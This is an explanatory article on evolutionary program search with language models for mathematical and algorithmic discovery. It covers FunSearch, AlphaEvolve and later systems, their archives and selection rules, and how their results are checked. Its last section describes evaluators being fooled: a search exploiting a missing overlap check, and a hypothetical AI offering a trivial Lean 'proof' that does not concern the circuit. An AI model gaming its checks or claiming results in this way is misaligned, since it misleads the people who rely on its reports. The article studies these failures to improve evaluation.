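# Evolutionary search and automated scientific discovery by AI systems: what has been shown and what has not

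## What evolutionary discovery by AI is and where it came from

Evolutionary discovery by AI is a search method in which a language model writes possible solutions as computer programs, another program scores them, and the model rewrites the better ones. Since 2023 researchers have used it to find mathematical objects that beat published records, algorithms that need fewer steps, and improvements to the software and chips of large data centres. The method combines evolutionary algorithms, which computer scientists have studied since at least the 1970s, with language models that can write code.

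A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces sentences or working code by adding one predicted piece after another. It produces false statements and faulty code just as fluently, which is a serious drawback in a tool for making discoveries.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a collection of candidate solutions, called the population. It makes altered copies of some candidates (mutation), sometimes combines parts of two (crossover), scores the results, and gives those with high scores a better chance of being copied in the next round (selection). The procedure requires a way of altering candidates that occasionally improves them and a score that registers the improvement, but it doesn't require an understanding of the problem.

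The score comes from an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns a number. In the systems covered here, the candidates are programs and the language model supplies the mutations. Its prompt contains one or more earlier programs from a stored pool, called the archive, and it responds with a program intended to be better. The evaluator runs the new program, the archive stores it with its score, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

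### Hard to find, easy to check

The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. IAIFI, a research institute for artificial intelligence and fundamental physics, gives the example of sudoku, where anyone can verify a completed grid in seconds but filling one in takes far longer. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, point out that many optimisation problems in computer science are similar. A computer can quickly measure how good a proposed solution is, but most experts believe no fast procedure exists for finding the best one.

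A language model can be wrong nearly all the time on such problems and still be useful, because the evaluator discards the failures with little computation. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also require a graded score, so that the search can rank a slightly better candidate above a slightly worse one, and a way to isolate the part of the program that needs improving. If the task is to satisfy as many as possible of a long list of logical conditions, the number satisfied is a graded score. Theorem proving has no obvious equivalent, because it is unclear how to score a failed proof.

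### From hand-written mutations to AlphaTensor

Researchers were evolving programs long before language models existed. Koza (1997), in *Genetic Programming*, describes a method that breeds computer programs by analogues of natural selection, mutation and sexual recombination, and credits John Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* as pioneering work. A typical mutation in genetic programming treats the program as a tree of operations, cuts off a branch at a random point and grows a random new branch there, which guarantees that the offspring will at least run. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) notes that altering the text one character at a time would be very naive, because the number of possible edits explodes.

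Someone has to write the mutation rules, however, and rules that suit one domain may miss important changes in another. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make the mutations instead. The model had learned from code changes and programmers' descriptions of them, so its edits resembled those a person might make. In the main experiment, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs, each of which builds a walking robot in a simulated world called Sodarace. The original model's training data contained nothing about Sodarace. Sodarace is a toy domain, and the experiment did not address an open problem.

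In October 2022, DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, a system that tackled an open problem without a language model or an evolving population. It searched for ways to multiply two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The method taught in school needs 8 multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7, and applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7² = 49.

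Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, relied on a known equivalence. One can represent the multiplication of n×n matrices as a fixed three-dimensional array of zeros and ones, the tensor Tₙ. Suppose someone manages to write it as a sum of R simple terms,

Tₙ = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R,

where each term is a product of three vectors. That sum translates directly into a multiplication method with R multiplications. The researchers turned the hunt for short sums into a single-player game. The player starts from Tₙ, subtracts one simple term per move, loses a point for every move, and finishes on reaching an array of zeros. AlphaTensor improved by reinforcement learning, which means that it played many games and adjusted its network according to the scores. A finished game cannot yield a wrong algorithm, since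 the subtracted terms must add up to Tₙ. The system found a method with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0), and in ordinary arithmetic it cut the count for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

AlphaTensor showed that a learning system could beat long-standing human records on a problem whose solutions can be checked exactly. But its game, network design and artificial training examples were all specific to tensors, so a different problem would have needed a different system.

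### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, which several of the same researchers published in *Nature* in December 2023, removed most of that specialisation. It used an existing code-writing model, Codey, without training it further on the problems. To apply FunSearch to a new problem, a user writes a new evaluator and a new program outline. The name is short for "searching in the function space", because the system searches for a program that generates the answer rather than for the answer itself.

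Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of n numbers that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero in every position, counting modulo 3. Geometrically, this means that no three of them lie on a line. *Constructions for the cap set problem* explains that the case n = 4 corresponds to the card game SET, in which each card has four features with three possible values each. A cap set is then a collection of cards that contains no SET, and the largest such collection has 20 cards.

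Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set only up to dimension n = 6. Dimension 8 has 6,561 vectors, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch contained 496 of them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possible selections at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, which is too many to try them all.

The evaluator for this problem is a few lines of code that check whether a set is a cap set and, if so, return its size. The researchers also fixed most of the solving program in advance. It goes through the vectors in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that gave every vector a priority of zero. One evolved function produces a cap set of 512 vectors. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, only 4 of 140 runs reached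 512.

Mathematicians measure how fast the maximum size c_n grows with the dimension n by the capacity C, the smallest number that c_n^(1/n) never exceeds. *New lower bounds for cap sets* explains how copies of a cap set of size a in dimension k combine into one of size aᵐ in dimension mk, so any single cap set gives a lower bound of a^(1/k) on C. The 20 vectors in dimension 4 give C ≥ 20^(1/4), about 2.115, and a set of 112 in dimension 6 gives about 2.1955. FunSearch's set of 512 vectors in dimension 8 was a record for that dimension, but it gives only about 2.181, so it did not improve the lower bound on C.

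To improve that bound, the team searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones more efficiently than by plain copying. FunSearch raised the record from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the evolved function and noticed that the twelve coordinates fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any group left the admissible set unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which left fewer candidates to consider and made it possible to search larger cases. The bound rose to 2.2194 and then to 2.2202.

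The gain of 0.0022 is the largest in 20 years, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues say, but it closed only about 0.4 per cent of the gap to the best upper bound, 2.756. FunSearch also did not find the admissible set behind the figure of 2.2194 without the symmetry that the researchers had identified in the code. Zhai and colleagues' *X-evolve* (2025) has since reported a higher bound of 2.2203, and *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) cites another lower bound that E. Naslund announced in September 2026.

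To test whether the search needed a language model, the FunSearch team built a version that used hand-written random mutations instead. They listed arithmetic operations and common numerical functions, set probabilities for inserting, deleting and changing them, and tuned the process while looking at FunSearch's best programs. They still kept finding operations that they had to add by hand. The target was an admissible set of 3,003 vectors. The language-model version reached it in two runs out of five, after about two million programs. No run with random mutations got closer than 240 vectors to the target, even after more than 50 million programs. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* adds that the random version still did better than the team had expected, which suggests that the program outline and the selection process contributed a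 good part of the search's success.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The main change from FunSearch, which evolved one short function, is that AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
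| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | none | better results |
| Content of the prompt | earlier solutions | earlier solutions, background material and feedback |
| Score | one metric | several at once |

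This comparison comes from the developers of both systems and describes typical use, not a controlled experiment. The drop from millions of samples to thousands made it possible to work on problems with slow evaluators, such as those that require training a neural network to obtain one score. It does not mean that a search became a thousand times cheaper, because evaluating each candidate can take much more computing. The FunSearch team estimated that an experiment with two million programs cost $800 to $1,400, whereas Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on evaluating a single candidate.

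AlphaEvolve was also applied to matrix multiplication, although, unlike AlphaTensor, it was not designed specifically for that problem. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports a method that multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor had not improved on Strassen's algorithm in that setting.

### Kinds of discovery and how to check them

Researchers use the word "discovery" for quite different kinds of results, and how much a high score proves depends on the kind.

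A construction is an explicit mathematical object with a stated property. Anyone can check it by verifying the property, however the object was found. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that, in dimension 8, claiming the maximum exceeds 496 means claiming that some cap set with more than 496 vectors exists, so one example proves the claim. Such a construction establishes a bound, a proven limit on an unknown quantity. The 512-vector cap set proves that the maximum is at least 512 but leaves open whether 513 is possible. Verifying the property does not show whether the object is new, which only a search of the literature can answer.

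A proof establishes a statement for every case it covers. Mathematicians check that each step follows from what came before, either by reading the proof or by using a proof assistant, a program that accepts only steps permitted by formal rules. Results often combine a construction with a proof. The bound of 2.2202 depends on an admissible set, which a computer can verify, and on a theorem about combining cap sets, which people proved. AlphaTensor produced efficient methods for multiplying a special type of matrix by a vector, but only at small sizes. Fawzi and colleagues saw a pattern in these methods, extended it to all sizes and proved that the resulting method works.

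Checking a faster program means confirming that it still gives the right output and that it runs faster on the inputs people use. Tests on random inputs can expose an error but cannot rule one out. When AlphaEvolve rewrote code for attention, the core operation of most current language models, its developers compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. For another routine, the developers allowed changes only to how the calculation is divided into blocks, which cannot affect the result, and set aside half of their input sizes to test whether the speed-up carried over. A program that uses fewer operations is not necessarily faster. Communications of the ACM described AlphaTensor's results as "more theoretical than practical at this point".

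An empirical finding is a claim about how something behaves on data or in the physical world, and researchers test it on fresh data. In FunSearch's work on bin packing, for example, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin immediately while using as few bins as possible. FunSearch evolved a rule on simulated sequences of 5,000 items. On sequences of 100,000 items, the rule used 0.03 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 per cent more for a standard rule that picks the fullest bin with room. This is good evidence that the evolved rule works well when item sizes follow the same statistical distribution, but it does not guarantee good results on other distributions.

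Claims about why a method works also need testing, because they can be wrong even when the method's output is sound. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes an agent that followed the steps of the scientific method and wrote a competitive program for finding patterns in DNA. Smith then registered a plan before testing versions of the agent with parts of the procedure removed or changed. Seven of ten did no better than independent sampling, which means asking the same model for many solutions from the task description alone and keeping the best.

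A hypothesis is a claim that has not yet been tested. In mathematics it is usually called a conjecture, which *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* defines as a statement that people suspect to be true but have not proven in all cases. A proof or a counterexample settles it. In biology or chemistry the test is usually an experiment, and Novikov and colleagues place tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope. A system can still rank hypotheses, for instance by asking a language model which of two looks more promising. The ranking may help a laboratory decide what to try first, but it does not test any of the hypotheses.

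## How the search writes, stores and selects programs

To start AlphaEvolve, a user supplies an evaluator and a first program, which has to run but can be very crude. The user can also add background on the problem. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop that Novikov and colleagues write in six lines of code. With plainer names, it looks like this:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, others = archive.sample()
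    prompt = build_prompt(parent, others)
    edit   = model.write(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)
    scores = evaluator.run(child)
    archive.add(child, scores)
```

Most of the systems that came after AlphaEvolve keep this loop and change how one or two of its lines work.

### An example: packing 26 circles

The task is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358, a gain of about 0.07 per cent. Developers of later systems have used the same problem to compare their systems with AlphaEvolve.

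A candidate is a program that outputs a centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a radius rᵢ for each circle, 78 numbers in all. The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square,

rᵢ ≤ min(xᵢ, yᵢ, 1 − xᵢ, 1 − yᵢ),

and that no two circles overlap,

rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ distance between centres i and j.

That makes 26 checks against the walls and 325 checks between pairs. If a packing passes them all, its score is the sum of the radii. *ExpEvolve* (2026) uses a variant in which the candidate supplies only the centres. Once the centres are fixed, finding the best radii is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

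A crude first program might arrange 25 circles of radius 0.1 in five rows of five, for a total radius of 2.5. A 26th circle of radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1), about 0.041, fits in the gap between four of the others. This raises the total to 2.541, so nearly all of the difficulty is in gaining the last 0.1.

Computers store decimals with limited precision, so an evaluator also needs a rule for how much overlap to allow. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, compared the rules of three systems. AlphaEvolve allows none, ShinkaEvolve allows one ten-millionth, and OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, allows one millionth. Wang and colleagues used OpenEvolve's rule, but shrinking all 26 radii by a millionth would lower their sum by only 0.000026. Their best packing scores 2.63598308 against AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276, a lead too large for the tolerance to explain. Their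 lead over ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598283 is only 0.00000025. A tolerance of one ten-millionth could produce that difference, so the two can be ranked only if both packings passed the same check.

### One turn of the loop

At the start of a turn, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from the archive to modify, along with a few others to use as inspiration. Suppose the parent is the program that lays out the grid.

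The prompt contains the parent's code, the other programs, their scores, and instructions for proposing a change. Users can add equations, code snippets or whole research papers. They can also supply alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, from which AlphaEvolve picks at random to get more varied answers. In a separate step, the model can also suggest instructions and context for later prompts. AlphaEvolve keeps these suggestions in a second database and evolves them alongside the programs.

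The human-written part of a circle-packing prompt can contain a good deal of knowledge about the problem. The prompts that Wang and colleagues adapted from OpenEvolve include suggestions to use circles of different sizes, place some at corners and edges, and put larger ones near the centre. They also include the score to beat, 2.635.

*DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) tested which part of the feedback the model needs, using an AlphaEvolve-style search on five tasks with smaller OpenAI models. Hiding all scores from the prompt made little difference. The result on a hexagon-packing problem fell from 0.972 to 0.970, and the result on one other task rose slightly. Choosing the earlier programs at random, with scores still visible, lowered the hexagon result to 0.786 and also worsened results on the other four tasks. The scores matter mainly because they determine which programs get into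 the prompt, and the model can build on good programs without seeing their scores.

Next, a model writes the edit. AlphaEvolve used two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash is faster and produces most of the ideas, while the more capable Pro occasionally contributes better ones. Two comment lines in the program, EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END, mark the code that the model may change. In the circle example, the function that chooses the positions would go between the markers, and the code that passes the 78 numbers to the evaluator would stay outside. A program can contain several such blocks, so parts of an existing codebase can be evolved without reorganising it.

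In AlphaEvolve, the model normally quotes an exact passage of the parent program and supplies a replacement, which the system then swaps in to produce the child. If the code is short or needs a complete rewrite, the model can return the whole block instead. Either way, the child may fail to run. ShinkaEvolve checks whether an edit has changed protected code and, if so, requests a new edit.

The evaluator then runs the child, using the same procedure for every kind of edit. Suppose that the edit enlarges the 26th circle of the grid to a radius of 0.05. Its centre is 0.141 from those of its neighbours, which have a radius of 0.1, so the circles overlap and the packing is invalid. Another edit might also shrink the four neighbours by 0.01 each to make room. That packing is valid but scores only 2.510, because the 26th circle gains about 0.009 in radius while the four neighbours lose 0.04 in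 total. A more complex edit might add a routine that moves all 26 centres at once and keeps any change that raises the sum of the radii.

If a full evaluation takes a lot of compute, users can order the tests from easiest to hardest, so that a weak child program fails a small test before it reaches a larger one. AlphaEvolve also runs many turns in parallel, so that one slow evaluation doesn't hold up every later proposal.

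Finally, the child enters the archive with its scores and output, and can become a parent itself. Large changes build up over many turns. The program that found the 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices took 15 mutations, which altered its starting values, its optimiser and the quantity it minimised.

### Choosing what to evolve

The same packing problem can be set up in four ways, and the choice determines what the model's edits can accomplish.

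The most direct option is to evolve the object itself, here the list of 78 numbers, as classical evolutionary algorithms often do. This is probably a poor choice for circle packing, because moving one circle usually requires small, exact changes to its neighbours, and a language model editing decimals in a text cannot calculate them. It makes more sense for an object that is short enough to read and whose parts can change independently.

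A second possibility is to evolve a function that builds the object from scratch, as FunSearch did. In the crude grid, for example, two nested loops describe 25 circles. Novikov and colleagues suspect that this works best when good solutions are highly symmetric, because a short program can then describe them. For less symmetric solutions, they expect better results from evolving a search algorithm, which looks for a good object for a fixed amount of time and returns the best one it finds.

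*EvoAlloc* (2026) prints part of an evolved search program for the 26 circles. The program starts from several layouts, including a hexagonal one and a concentric one. It improves each layout by simulated annealing, which makes random moves and sometimes accepts a worse position to avoid getting stuck. It then refines the centres with a more precise method, calculates the best radii by linear programming, and returns the best packing from all the starts. The language model wrote this procedure, which finds the coordinates by ordinary numerical computation.

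The 26-circle problem gives some support to the advice about symmetry. According to Wang and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's packing is symmetric and their own slightly better one is not, so a search restricted to symmetric constructions would have missed the better one. OpenEvolve's developers used the two approaches in sequence, first evolving a function that builds a packing and then evolving a search algorithm that can start from the result. Wang and colleagues mixed the two, requesting an explicit construction in 30 per cent of their prompts and a stronger approach, usually a search, in the other 70 per cent.

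The remaining option is to evolve the object and the search algorithm together. Novikov and colleagues did this for many of their mathematical problems, especially those with fast evaluators. Each new program started from the best construction found so far and had a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Programs that make large gains from a random start did well early on but later gave way to programs that make fine adjustments. Because several programs in succession often produce the final object, running only the last one from a random start may not reproduce it. This is a reason to publish the object as well as the code.

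A search that proposes few programs can still use a lot of compute, because each evolved search program may run for many minutes. The programs also differ in speed. Wang and colleagues report that their final program finds its packing in about 3 seconds, while the one that ShinkaEvolve found takes about 75.

### The archive: islands and MAP-Elites

The simplest selection rule is hill climbing, which always uses the best program so far as the parent. In the circle example, a well-tuned grid program would be the parent every time. Most small edits to it lower the score, and a program based on a different layout would not become a parent until it outscored the grid. Jiang and colleagues add that a model repeatedly given the same parent tends to propose the same kinds of change. An archive therefore has to balance exploitation (working on programs that already score well) against exploration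 (working on programs that score less well but might lead further).

One way to preserve variety is to divide the archive into islands. The islands usually start from the same program, but each holds its own population and draws parents only from it. One island might end up with grids and another with spirals. Occasionally a program migrates to another island, so that a useful trick can spread. ShinkaEvolve does not let an island's best program migrate, which keeps the islands from becoming alike. In the runs reported by *ExpEvolve*, ShinkaEvolve used five islands, an archive of 40 programs, and a migration every ten generations.

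MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, sorts candidates by type and keeps the best of each. A new program has to beat only the current best of its own type. If the types for circle packing were grids, spirals and packings found by numerical optimisation, the search would keep the best spiral even if a hundred optimised packings scored higher.

Types of program are not easy to define. *SpecEvo* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes each program by 16 numbers. Eight measure the structure of the code, and eight come from a numerical representation of the model's own description of its strategy. The archive has at most 50 niches, each defined by a point in this 16-dimensional space. A new program competes in the niche with the nearest point and enters only if it beats the program already there. After every 50 evaluations, the system recalculates the niches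 to fit the programs in the archive.

SpecEvo also adjusts the balance between exploitation and exploration during the search. It ranks the archived programs by score and chooses the program of rank r as the parent with probability proportional to r^(−β). While the search is making progress, β is close to 2, so the best of 50 programs is chosen about 62 per cent of the time. As the search stalls, β falls towards 0.3, and that share drops to about 5 per cent. The search counts as fully stalled after 100 evaluations without a new best score, or after 20 in which no program has entered the archive.

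AlphaEvolve combines islands with MAP-Elites. Its developers say only that these methods inspired its archive, and they do not give the archive's size. They found that scoring programs on several measures often improves the result even when only one measure matters. They think this is because programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, which gives the prompts more varied ideas.

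The size of the archive can also affect results. OpenEvolve's archive holds up to 70 programs by default. Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 10,000 and found that a larger archive gave better final results as they used more computing for the search. A small archive may discard programs that would have become useful later in a long search.

### Changing how parents are selected

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, was designed to need fewer evaluations. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, give each program i a weight

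wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − F̃)) × 1/(1 + Nᵢ),

where Fᵢ is its score, F̃ is the median score, Nᵢ is the number of children it already has, and λ sets how strongly the score counts. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 for a program with the median score. Take a strong program for which σ is 0.9 and which already has nine children. Its weight is 0.09. A median program that has never been a parent has a weight of 0.5, so it is more than five times as likely to be the next parent. The rule thus moves on from a good program that has already had many chances.

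ShinkaEvolve also tries to avoid evaluating near-copies. It compares the code of each new program with the programs on the same island, and if the similarity exceeds 0.95, it uses a language model to judge whether the difference is meaningful. It also chooses among several language models, favouring those whose recent edits have improved on the parent programs. Large improvements count disproportionately more than small ones, which rewards models that propose bold changes.

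On the 26-circle problem, ShinkaEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's score within 150 program evaluations. Three things helped keep that number small. The search used several of the strongest models then available. Its default prompt, which *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) prints in full, includes the best known score and advice on the layout. The evolved programs also run long numerical searches of their own.

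Lange and colleagues also compared selection rules within ShinkaEvolve. Hill climbing improved quickly and then levelled off, while the weighted rule kept improving. Filtering out near-copies by measured similarity helped substantially, and adding a language model's assessment helped only a little more. The benefit of adapting the choice of model is less clear, since Lange and colleagues call it slight in one place and significant in another.

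ShinkaEvolve's weighting formula stays the same throughout a run. AdaEvolve changes its settings at three levels as it runs: how widely to explore within an island, how much of the budget each island gets, and when to introduce new guidance because the search has stalled. EvoX goes further and evolves the selection policy itself, which chooses the parents, the inspiring programs and the kind of edit to request. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) point out that AdaEvolve and EvoX still work within limits set by their designers. EvoX, for example, replaces its policy only when a fixed progress monitor triggers the change.

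Ha and colleagues compared SpecEvo with AdaEvolve, EvoX and OpenEvolve, limiting each run to three hours and averaging results over three runs. SpecEvo scored highest, and its model use cost roughly 50 to 80 per cent less. It uses a cheap model to write most programs and calls an expensive one only at intervals. When the search is going well, the expensive model combines ideas from different niches. When progress slows, it repairs the best program, and after a longer stall it proposes an approach not yet in the archive. The comparison, which comes from SpecEvo's developers, suggests that choosing which model to call can matter as much as choosing which parent program to give it, at least when money is the constraint.

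### Changing the model during the search

AlphaEvolve never changes its language model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. Anything learned during the search is stored in the archive and the prompts, so the model would start the next problem no better at searching than before. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover also update the weights during the search, using reinforcement learning with the evaluator's scores as the reward.

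Training on these scores, unlike ordinary search, could teach the model to return a program that already scores well, because most edits to a near-record program make it worse. ThetaEvolve therefore gives a negative reward to any child that is equivalent to a program in its archive. It also penalises missing edits, crashes and invalid packings by different amounts, so that coming closer to a working program improves the reward.

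With this system, Wang and colleagues beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing using an open model of only 8 billion parameters. Each step of the search produced 512 programs, 16 edits for each of 32 parents. The weight updates can't fully explain that record, because the same system also beat AlphaEvolve with the weights fixed. Across four problems, however, runs with training did better than runs without it. A model trained on one problem also made faster progress when later used without further training, and some of this benefit carried over to other problems.

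Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent candidate. TTT-Discover therefore gives exponentially more weight to the highest-scoring attempts. It also returns to the archived candidates that have led to the best results.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, report results for TTT-Discover after 50 search steps. One task is Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where a construction gives an upper bound on an unknown constant, so lower is better. Using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 with weight updates and 0.380945 with fixed weights. AlphaEvolve's original paper reported 0.380924. On another problem, a smaller model did marginally better with fixed weights (1.505242) than with updates (1.50525).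 The results with weight updates come from TTT-Discover's developers and those with fixed weights from runs by Liu and colleagues, so differences this small don't settle how much the training contributed.

### Storing lessons as well as programs

Updating a large model takes a lot of computation, and a written note can carry some of the same information. Every few generations, ShinkaEvolve has a language model summarise what recent programs tried and what worked, and adds the model's recommendations to later prompts. In the circle example, a note might record that optimising the radii separately has helped and that fixed grids have stopped improving.

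Liu and colleagues built a system of this kind, called TTME, to see whether notes could replace weight updates altogether. It keeps guidelines, which cover practical matters such as an error that repeatedly crashes programs, and strategies, which describe ideas taken from edits that raised the score. For each parent, the model selects strategies that seem likely to help and turns them into specific instructions. It writes half of the new programs with these instructions and half without them, so that the search does not only recombine old ideas.

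This memory replaces the weight updates in the frameworks of TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve. On the minimum overlap problem, TTME reached 0.380862, slightly better than TTT-Discover's 0.380876 with the same model. It also beat the published results of weight updating on the other four mathematical tasks. The most persuasive result is that TTME needed 83 to 85 per cent fewer arithmetic operations and 48 to 58 per cent less time. Its leads in score are mostly small, and the comparison again takes the results for weight updating from earlier papers. Each experiment also covers only a single problem, so the results do not show whether notes from one problem would help with the next, as ThetaEvolve's trained models sometimes did.

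Lessons can also replace some of the code in a prompt. A long program may contain one good idea among hundreds of unrelated lines. DeltaEvolve records how each child program differs from its parent, why it was changed, and how the change affected the score. Its prompts show the current parent in full, but most earlier programs appear only as summaries of their changes. On average over tasks from five fields, Jiang and colleagues found solutions at least as good as those of searches that store full programs, using about 37 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and that providers charge for).

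Sharing one note across all prompts may push the whole search in the same direction. SpecEvo rewrites its advice after every 50 evaluations but includes it in only 35 per cent of the prompts for its cheap models, so most proposals are still made without it.

### Letting an agent run the search

In all of these systems, code that people wrote in advance selects which earlier programs the model sees. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that this becomes harder to justify as models improve, because models' training text already describes methods such as MAP-Elites at length and no single selection rule is best for every problem. They also cite a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies in which none reliably beat a simple baseline. They propose giving the search to a coding agent instead, a language model that can run commands, write its own tools and decide what to do next.

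CORAL was a similar, earlier system. Its agents run for a long time, choose which past attempts to consult, and share attempts, notes and skills as files. CORAL interrupts agents at regular intervals and restarts their sessions.

AgentDiscover stores the history in a database that records every candidate, the ideas behind it and the candidates it descends from. An agent that wants to follow MAP-Elites can retrieve the best candidate for each idea with one query. It can also query for something else, or abandon the method halfway through. For circle packing, it might look up which layouts have stopped improving and run a quick experiment of its own with a new one before submitting a program. The evaluator runs on a separate server that the agent can't alter. The server returns the score and a short message about the state of the search, including how many submissions remain.

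An agent that works for hours builds up a long record of its own reasoning, which takes a lot of compute to reread and tends to keep the agent on its earlier ideas. AgentDiscover therefore ends a session when the agent has stalled or the record takes too much compute to reread. A new agent then starts with an empty context but the same database and tools. An optional second agent reads the transcripts of finished sessions and writes advice on how to search rather than on the problem.

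Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested AgentDiscover on Anthropic's kernel builder task, where the goal is a program that runs in as few processor cycles as possible. All the systems in the comparison used the same model, Claude Opus 5, and had the same budget. AgentDiscover's program ran in 960 cycles, the fewest in the comparison. On eleven mathematical and systems tasks from the paper that introduced CORAL, AgentDiscover matched or beat every published result obtained with the same model.

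The kernel builder result is the more informative of the two because that test held both the model and the spending equal, and searches using the same model can still spend different amounts. It still doesn't isolate the effect of letting the agent choose its own strategy, because AgentDiscover also lets the agent run experiments before submitting, write tools that later sessions can use, and start afresh when stuck. Any of these could also help a search with a fixed selection rule.

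## What the evaluator can check and how it is fooled

Only the evaluator connects a search to the problem, however the search chooses its parents, edits and models. The archive keeps whatever scores well, so any quality that the score leaves out can get worse unnoticed. Suppose the evaluator for the 26 circles checked whether they crossed the walls but not whether they overlapped. The highest-scoring packing would put all 26 circles at the centre of the square, each with a radius of 0.5, and would score 13, about five times the real record.

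The evaluator's rules also determine what a search can find. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve to schedule database transactions. Transactions finish sooner when those that use the same data don't collide. When the scheduler had to run quickly and without advance information about the transactions' operations, the search only rediscovered a published method, which the model had probably seen in training. Without those restrictions, the same models found schedules that finish 34 per cent sooner than that method's.

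### From exact checks to a model's opinion

Evaluators differ in how much a high score proves. The strongest evaluators check an object directly against its definition. For cap sets, this check uses only whole numbers, so it has no rounding errors.

An evaluator has to round an answer made of decimals before checking that it is exact. AlphaEvolve's programs for matrix multiplication adjust numbers gradually, so they might end with an entry of 0.4998 and terms that add up to almost the right tensor. The resulting method would give slightly wrong products. Novikov and colleagues therefore round every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer during evaluation, so 0.4998 becomes 0.5, and the answer passes only if the rounded terms add up to the tensor exactly. The prompt also asks for programs that produce near-integer solutions, and one evolved program added a penalty for entries far from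 integers or half-integers.

Rounding can make the evaluator reject a correct answer, such as a method that needs an entry of 1/3, but it cannot make it accept a wrong one. The best circle packings have no simple values to round to, so the evaluator can accept packings whose circles overlap by less than its tolerance.

Someone has to translate a claim into a formal language before a proof assistant can check it, and the assistant checks only the translation. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) mentions an ambiguous problem of Paul Erdős that needed a second proof once its intended reading was clear. It also gives a small example from quantum computing, in which three operations called CNOT gates together swap two quantum bits. An AI system could prove that the circuit performs the swap, then claim to prove that it uses three gates by showing that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. Both proofs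 would be valid, but the second doesn't involve the circuit.

Timing a program on real hardware gives a true figure for that machine and that input. The score may still reward the wrong trade-off. Cheng and colleagues evolved a program that reorders a table before a language model reads it, so that the model can reuse work from one row to the next. The score was

0.5 × hit rate + 0.5 × 1/(1 + running time),

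where the hit rate is the share of text that the model can reuse. If the running time falls from 3 to 1, the second term rises from 0.125 to 0.25, which is enough to make up for a loss of 25 percentage points in the hit rate. By iteration 32 the search had found a program that was faster but grouped the rows less well. Later programs recovered the loss, and the final one ran three times as fast as the published method with a similar hit rate.

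A simulator uses a simplified model in place of the real system, so each test needs far fewer resources. The 34 per cent gain in transaction scheduling came from a simulator in which every operation takes one unit of time. Operations in a real database take different amounts of time, so a schedule tuned to equal durations could lose some of its advantage there.

Tests on sampled inputs can't detect failures on inputs outside the sample. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues evolved a scheduler for jobs on spot instances, cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. When the evaluator used only one pattern of availability, the evolved scheduler did worse on workloads outside the evaluation set.

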